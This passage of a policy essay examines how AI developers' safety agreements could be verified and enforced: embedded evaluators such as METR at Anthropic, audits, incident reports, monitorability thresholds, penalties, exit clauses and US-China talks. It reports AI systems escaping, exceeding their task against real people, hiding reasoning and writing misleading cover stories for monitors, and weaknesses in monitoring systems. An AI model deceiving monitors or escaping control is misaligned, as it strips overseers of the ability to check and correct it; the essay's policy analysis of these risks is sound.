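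### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay calls for embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees because the bank knows more about its risks than outsiders do.

Anthropic has since begun to do this. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees receive company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, unless someone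 approves an exception, details of its models' architecture.

METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require cuts to material in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified and what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and weaker rights to publish.

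Evaluators can't see the architecture because they also work with other companies and might leak it by accident. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access. To limit leaks, the contract separates the six evaluators from the rest of METR. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

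### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and strong social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had itself disclosed these ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

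Gyges wrote the criticism a month before Anthropic published its terms. The terms address part of it by giving METR the right to publish, but they do not let METR order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, so the comparison with banking is weakest on this point.

Evaluators' financial ties raise a similar problem. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic this autumn, only free use of the company's models. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic would prefer that a pooled fund or government eventually provide the money, but neither arrangement exists yet.

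Alder and Birch could set up a small version of that fund. Each would pay a year's fees in advance, the fund would assign the evaluators, and neither firm could dismiss an evaluator without the other's consent. Birch could not then easily replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The fund would also have to keep each firm's product plans from the other, for the antitrust reasons already given.

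### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best available test of what outsiders can verify. The work began in August, before the new terms, and Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try the models.

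Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's capability index alone, the rate was about 1.9 times its earlier level, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

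Suppose an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate. METR's best estimate would have put Anthropic over the cap, but Anthropic could have pointed to a reasonable analysis that put it under. Eleven weeks of deep access did not settle the question, so drafters should be wary of any limit that depends on measuring the speed of progress.

The access did reveal information unavailable to the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report was less sure, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's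 early warning threshold.

That review came out sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. A 90-day waiting period that started on 15 July would have ended three weeks before the review came out. Evaluators who are meant to enforce a waiting period therefore need a way to warn the other members, or an administrator, before they finish writing their review.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a good reason to withhold it if one wants the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in another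 Anthropic risk report justified on balance. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check covered how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which is close to what Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing would limit. A company that has only volunteered for a check can withdraw it, so a signed agreement would have to list the checks that members may not withdraw.

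METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR raises the more basic worry that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rivals could then copy what works, and outside scientists could tell a good evaluator from one that favours the companies. This is a strong objection to agreements that depend on judging a model safe. It matters less for an approval rule, because "the agent bought $25,000 of desks without asking" is a precise claim that another tester can try to reproduce.

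### Audits, incident reports, computing records and whistleblowers

An evaluator will miss things, so members would also want other sources of evidence. The table gives my rough estimates for a typical frontier developer.

| Source | What it detects best | Speed | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, including embedded evaluators | Training objectives, internal use, weak safeguards | Weeks or months | Many, though only to the auditor |
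| Incident reports | Agents that have already exceeded their limits | Days or weeks after the company notices | Few, mainly security weaknesses |
| Training-compute records | Large undeclared training runs | Days with automatic logs, otherwise months | The size and timing of research projects |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Anywhere from days to years | Possibly any, depending on who receives the report |

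Audits can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. Bot Mutiny mentions a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Audits also catch carelessness in a company's evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not give enough evidence to show it.

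Incident reports can be quick. OpenAI disclosed its agent's September escape within five days. But these reports depend on the company noticing the incident and admitting to it. They also won't reveal an intentional breach. For example, if Birch sells an agent that skips approvals, it has no accident to report.

Evaluators should file incident reports too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own hacking tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations.

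Training-compute records are useful because an auditor can compare them with the chip-hours a cluster had available. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a developer's logs account for only 60 million, including idle time, the auditor can ask about the other 12 million. But the total doesn't show what the chips were doing, so a developer could label a capabilities project as safety research. It also doesn't show whether an agent asks for approval, since Birch can remove that step without any training.

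Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors. Without employees willing to talk, Mills could not have reported the debates about unreleased models. But anonymous sources may be mistaken, and outsiders cannot easily check what they say. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. It probably would not protect an engineer who reported that Birch's purchasing agent had broken a private agreement, so the members would have to promise in the contract not to retaliate and to waive confidentiality agreements for reports to the evaluator. If the engineer reported to Alder instead, Birch could lose trade secrets unrelated to the breach.

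### When models become harder to monitor

OpenAI's proposal would base the first capability threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use a second AI model to review the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

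Checking compliance is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The results come from AISI's tests of models before release. They fit what sources told Mills, who heard that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them.

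A monitorability threshold might therefore stop developers sooner than they expect, which is arguably its purpose. Members will then be tempted to loosen the test, so they have to settle its details beforehand. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows that a general promise that a model is "monitorable" means little, because a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. In its experiments, a monitor for security problems performed poorly even though there was evidence that the model represented the relevant information internally and that this influenced its behaviour. A monitor for a different property succeeded without any proof that the model's written reasoning was faithful.

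The contract should name the monitor, the tasks and the evidence that the monitor may read. It might, for example, require the monitor to catch 90% of planted violations. But a monitor that caught 90 out of 100 could have a true detection rate of about 83% to 94%. With 1,000 planted violations, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Members would also have to repeat the test with the monitor seeing only the model's actions, in case the model has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

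Alder's approval step depends less on reading a model's reasoning, because a person can look at the order itself. But if the agent writes the summary that person reads, it could leave out a cancellation fee, so the price and terms should come directly from the supplier.

### After someone removes the limit

Alder can sell a properly bounded agent to a customer who then automates the approvals. If the agent runs on Alder's servers, Alder can spot this and suspend the account, but an inspector who tested the agent only before release would miss it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a wider gap between testing and real use, where agents work with operators who don't fully understand them and old software that nobody tested them on. Inspectors should therefore check approval records from real use, with customers' names removed.

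If Alder releases open weights, it can't see what customers do or suspend anyone. The approval step is usually part of the software around the model, so a programmer can delete it. Even if the developer has trained the model itself to request approval, somebody else can train it not to. An inspector can verify only what the developer released, so the other members learn very little about the agents people will build with it.

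For a capability limit, testers can partly solve this by removing the safeguards themselves before release. OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, training versions of it to be more dangerous so it could estimate the worst that others might do. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes. Such testing can show how much harm a modified model could do, but it can't stop others from removing the approval step.

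For purchasing agents, the countersigning service would be a better check, because it works no matter who modified the agent or where it runs. The countersignature has to come from something the agent can't operate, such as an app on the buyer's phone, and suppliers have to refuse orders that lack a countersignature. Many other agents have no supplier to perform this check. For example, an open-weight agent that writes code or sends emails on its owner's computer may never need anyone to accept its work.

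## Penalties, exit clauses and firms outside the agreement

Suppose a tester shows that Birch's agent bought $25,000 of desks without asking anyone. In the first payoff table, Alder could respond only by dropping its own limit, which punishes Birch by ending the agreement. A large enough penalty could make cheating unprofitable and keep the agreement in place, if somebody is willing to impose it.

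### Making a breach expensive

The size of the penalty needed depends mainly on how long detection takes. At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, Birch loses by cheating even without a fine if Alder finds out within four quarters and drops the limit for good. If discovery takes five quarters, Birch gains slightly, and a fine of about $1.6 million on the day of discovery would cancel the gain. If it takes eight, the fine has to be about $39 million. If Alder keeps its limit and Birch goes back to complying, the fine is the only deterrent, and it has to be about $31.5 million even for a four-quarter breach.

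Birch may refuse to pay after a quarrel, so each member could deposit the money with a neutral third party when it signs. An arbitrator could then decide whether a member forfeits its deposit. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. They might well enforce this deposit, because in the table Alder loses $7 for every $6 that Birch gains.

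In 1926, members of a European steel cartel paid into a common fund and owed $4 for every ton they produced above their quotas. German mills kept exceeding theirs, complained about the fines and negotiated a lower rate. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord do not require firms to deposit any money.

Publishing a breach is much easier, and METR already has the right to publish what it finds at Anthropic. But publicity drives away only customers who want the limit. News that Birch's agent doesn't ask for approval makes it more attractive to buyers who find approvals tedious.

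Withdrawing a certificate has the same weakness. In 2007 the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly produced wood, cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper over deforestation. The company did not promise to stop clearing natural forest until 2013, after campaigners had persuaded several large customers to leave. A certifier can withdraw Birch's certificate in a day, but this is a penalty only if the people who buy purchasing agents care about the certificate.

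Insurers can charge for the risk directly, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has developed a standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against that standard. An insurer would have to charge Birch an extra $6 million a quarter to remove its temptation entirely, but competition between insurers will keep the surcharge close to the claims they expect. Suppliers who complain about cancelled orders but never sue don't add to those claims.

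Procurement rules work when the buyer is large. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles on political neutrality, under contracts that make vendors pay for removing models that violate those principles. An agency could similarly refuse to buy any AI purchasing agent that lacks an approval step. This would discourage firms with many government customers from leaving out the step, but would have little effect on firms that don't sell to the government.

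A court could also treat the members' standard as the duty of care, the caution the law expects of a reasonable firm. American courts usually accept an industry standard as evidence of that duty, but not as conclusive evidence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. So a court could hold Birch liable even though it never signed the agreement, and complying with the standard might not protect Alder. But negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial losses, so most suppliers would have to rely on their contracts with the customer. A legislature could change that by giving suppliers a right to sue.

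The harshest sanction is to refuse Birch access to something it needs. Companies already do this individually. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China and other restricted regions. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store. A cloud provider could also make approvals a condition of hosting agents. Shared protocols offer less leverage. Anyone can download the Model Context Protocol specification, for example, and use it without permission.

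Neither company was punishing a breach of an agreement among rivals, which matters legally. If Alder and the other members jointly persuade a cloud provider to stop serving Birch, a court may call it a group boycott, which can violate antitrust law even when the boycotters mean well. A provider that sets its own published rule, and applies it to Alder too, faces much less legal risk.

### An entry clause that waits for enough firms

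Alder may hesitate to sign first, because it will lose customers if nobody follows. An assurance contract avoids this by binding nobody until enough firms have signed.

In a fictional market of five firms, Alder has 30% of sales, Birch 25%, Cedar 20%, Dogwood 15% and Elm 10%. The agreement covers a share s of the market. Each member gains 12s million dollars a quarter because suppliers trust agents more, and loses 8(1 − s) million as customers leave for firms outside the agreement. Its quarterly profit therefore changes by 20s − 8 million dollars.

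| Who is bound | Share covered | Change in each member's quarterly profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30% | −2 |
| Alder and Birch | 55% | +3 |
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 75% | +7 |
| All five | 100% | +12 |

Without an entry clause, Alder has to guess what the others will do. If only Birch might follow, Alder can expect to gain from signing only if it thinks the chance of that is above 40%. If the agreement instead takes effect only once it covers at least half the market, Alder can sign without trusting anyone. Either the agreement never starts and Alder loses nothing, or it starts and Alder gains at least $2 million.

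A threshold of 50% gives Cedar less reason to sign. Suppose a firm that stays outside gains $8 million a quarter by taking the members' customers and benefiting from the suppliers' greater trust. If Cedar expects only Alder and Birch to sign, it earns more outside than the $7 million it would gain by joining. At a threshold of 85%, the agreement cannot start without Cedar, because the other four firms cover only 80%. Cedar then signs, because it would gain at least $9 million by joining and nothing by staying out.

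Raising the threshold further gives small firms a veto. At 100%, Elm could demand special terms in return for its 10%. A similar rule has blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several still haven't. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required only eleven ratifications, from countries that used at least two-thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals. It took effect in 1989, less than sixteen months after countries adopted it.

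Anthropic's June offer to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same was a rough version of an assurance contract, but such an offer needs to specify which firms or what market share would trigger it. A high threshold increases the legal risk, because judges will consider that an agreement covering 85% of the market leaves customers few alternatives.

### Leaving, and responding to a rival

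The simplest exit clause releases every member as soon as one breaks the rule. This punishes a real breach quickly, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose each of the five firms takes one test a quarter, and 2% of tests wrongly report a breach. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%, and under this clause any false alarm could end the agreement. If a second, independent test has to confirm the first, the chance falls to less than 2%.

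Waiting for confirmation gives a real cheat more time. If Alder takes four quarters to discover a breach and must then give a quarter's notice before responding, Birch has five profitable quarters, which in the original example is just enough to make cheating pay. The drafters could shorten the notice or use the deposit to make up the difference. A clause for purchasing agents might read:

> If a test finds that a member's agents exceed the limit, the member has 14 days to respond and correct them. If an independent second test then finds the same breach, the other members may raise their own limits to the level found. They must restore the original limit within 30 days after the member complies.

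The rival-dependent clauses in developers' own frameworks have no equivalent of the last sentence. Under it, if Birch raised its threshold to $200,000 and later returned to $20,000, Alder would have to return too. The World Trade Organization works on a similar principle. A country that wins a dispute may impose trade barriers roughly equal to the harm it suffered, but only after the losing country has had a chance to comply with the ruling. A member can also disable this process. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

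If Alder matches Birch's breach, the suppliers are no better off and now receive cancelled orders from both firms. For purchasing agents, compensating Alder from Birch's deposit and keeping Alder's limit in place would usually be better. Money is a poor substitute for matching in secret research, where a lead may be permanent. A pacing agreement could let members shorten the waiting period on one model and then restore it, so that they can respond without starting an all-out race.

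A member may also want to leave without accusing anyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so the notice warned other countries but did not prevent the test. If Birch gave three months' notice, Alder could use the time to keep its customers from leaving. The clause should keep the limit and the inspections in force until the notice expires, so that Birch cannot build up a lead before it leaves.

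### Reviewing the limit

An approval threshold that is sensible this year may be pointless next year, so the members need a way to change it. OpenAI's proposal for "evolving limits" includes this idea but leaves open what evidence would justify a change. Unless the agreement specifies that evidence, the firm losing the most customers will argue for a higher limit, regardless of the accident figures.

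If customers approve 999 out of 1,000 orders under Alder's clause, the agent may have become reliable enough for a threshold of $40,000, or the customers may not be reading the orders. A test that plants bad orders among the real ones can show which explanation is right. The members might agree to raise the threshold if customers catch at least 95% of planted orders and reject fewer than 1% of real ones, and to lower it or redesign the approval screen if customers catch fewer than 80%. Someone other than the members should run the test.

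The Montreal Protocol's review clause has worked well. Expert panels report at least every four years, and a large enough majority of countries can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered, even for countries that voted against the change. In the original treaty, richer countries agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992, after new scientific findings, they had agreed to phase out most of these chemicals by 1996. The clause was easier to use because manufacturers had found substitutes.

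The drafters also have to decide whether the old limit lapses or continues if the members can't agree on a new one. If it lapses, any firm that wants no limit can block the review. If it continues, a firm that wants a looser limit has to persuade the others, though it may leave the agreement instead.

### Firms that never sign

New competitors ended more of the well-documented cartels than cheating did, so the members should expect trouble from firms outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol banned members from buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, which gave countries a strong reason to join. The equivalent for purchasing agents would be for suppliers to refuse large orders that lack a countersignature, whoever built the agent. Each supplier could adopt this rule to protect itself, but if Alder and Birch organised the refusals, they would again risk an antitrust case.

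With open-weight models, there may be no seller who can refuse a customer. Many customers will still rent computing power from a cloud company, which could require approvals for any agent it hosts. A customer that runs an agent on its own machines avoids that rule, but the agent still has to deal with suppliers.

Open weights do more damage to a capability cap. If members cap capability at their current level and an outsider's open model is eight months behind their best closed model, anyone will be able to download the same capability in about eight months. After that, the cap still restrains the members but protects the public only from stronger models. Axios reported that American developers and policymakers already feared this outcome because Chinese open-weight models were narrowing the gap. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, adds that Beijing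 is promoting open-source AI abroad, so American companies might also lose customers in other countries under a cap.

### Whether restraint hands China the lead

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. In an even race, it would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China might use them to dominate the United States, which he called "a very bad dilemma where there are no options".

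Amodei would give up about a quarter of the lead for caution. If the lead is only eight months, that is two months, far short of the extra year or two he now wants for safety research. He therefore rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

An American slowdown might shorten the lead by less than this suggests if it also slows Chinese developers, as Lifland and colleagues expect. If any American delay also delays Chinese developers by half as long, a two-month slowdown shortens the American lead by one month. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it may shrink as Chinese developers depend less on American work.

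The second reply is to widen the lead by controlling chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the ways to stay ahead are to accelerate or to hold back the adversary, and he prefers to rely on export controls. Anthropic argues in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

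Those figures overstate how far behind Chinese AI is. The Decoder notes that Chinese laboratories are still close to the frontier, partly because of smuggled chips and rented access to data centres abroad. A final training run may not need an enormous cluster. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that China may buy under licence, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. According to Kaplan, that is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. The experiments before such a run use much more computing power, so controls probably slow Chinese developers down, but they don't guarantee a lead long enough for a leisurely slowdown. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

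A longer lead does not protect a country from its own agents. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the internet using a network of hijacked computers. An American developer could cause that disaster even while well ahead of China. How much of the lead is worth giving up therefore depends on whether one fears losing control of American systems more than falling behind Chinese ones, and both risks are hard to estimate.

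Alder's approval step has little bearing on whether China takes the lead in frontier AI, because it limits a product rather than AI progress. A Chinese firm could take some of Alder's customers by selling an agent that orders without approval, but an extra hour on a laptop order doesn't slow research on American models.

### What the two governments have agreed

The remaining reply is that the United States can slow down more safely if China does too. By December 2026, talks between the two countries had not come close to a joint slowdown. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argued that neither country was ready to slow down, though both had plenty to discuss.

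| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Beijing but sign nothing |
| September | During Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agree on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI |

Stan (2026) reports the May outcome in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September both governments confirmed the result in almost identical words, except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements together. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described no major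 breakthroughs, but quoted a Beijing analyst who thought the emphasis on working-level contact could make relations more durable.

The incident channel could help if an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese company and the Chinese government had to decide whether the US government was responsible. But the announced terms do not define an incident or require either side to report one.

The November understanding is closer to a limit on autonomy. Bessent gave two versions of it, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second says AI may not be autonomous for "major military actions", so an AI system might still choose and attack a small target alone, depending on what counts as major. Unlike the approval rule with a $20,000 threshold,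 the second version doesn't define where the need for approval begins. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

None of this limits what companies build or sell. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, including those on China's access to chips in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true, since both armies have reasons to avoid an accidental war, but a deal on the pace of development would have to hold despite that competition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

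### Turning the agreement into law

An approval rule that works as a contract would probably work better as a law, because a law would solve several of these problems together. It would bind Cedar without an entry clause and fine Birch without a deposit, and no firm could leave by giving notice. Members would not need to organise a boycott of outsiders, and a legal requirement to include approvals would protect them from antitrust claims for obeying it. Inspectors could also demand records that a company would never volunteer.

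A contract is still useful as a trial. For example, Alder and Birch can discover within months that a 30-day spending total annoys hospitals, then rewrite it. Congress might take years to do the same. A weak federal law could also do harm if it overrode stronger state rules. No American statute would bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the White House accord legal force. But a law that copied the accord would require audits and board oversight without requiring any agent to ask for approval.

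The Trump administration is a larger obstacle. Basu reports that Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI on the day the companies signed the accord. A few days earlier, during Xi's visit, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders in November that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

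The same administration has imposed conditions on buyers and exporters. It restricts chip sales, sets terms for the language models that agencies buy, and in November added penalties to its policy on synthetic DNA. The government could make an approval step compulsory in the same way, by refusing to buy purchasing agents without one or to let contractors use them on federal work. Such a rule might not need a new statute, but private buyers could still choose Birch, and a later president could withdraw the rule.
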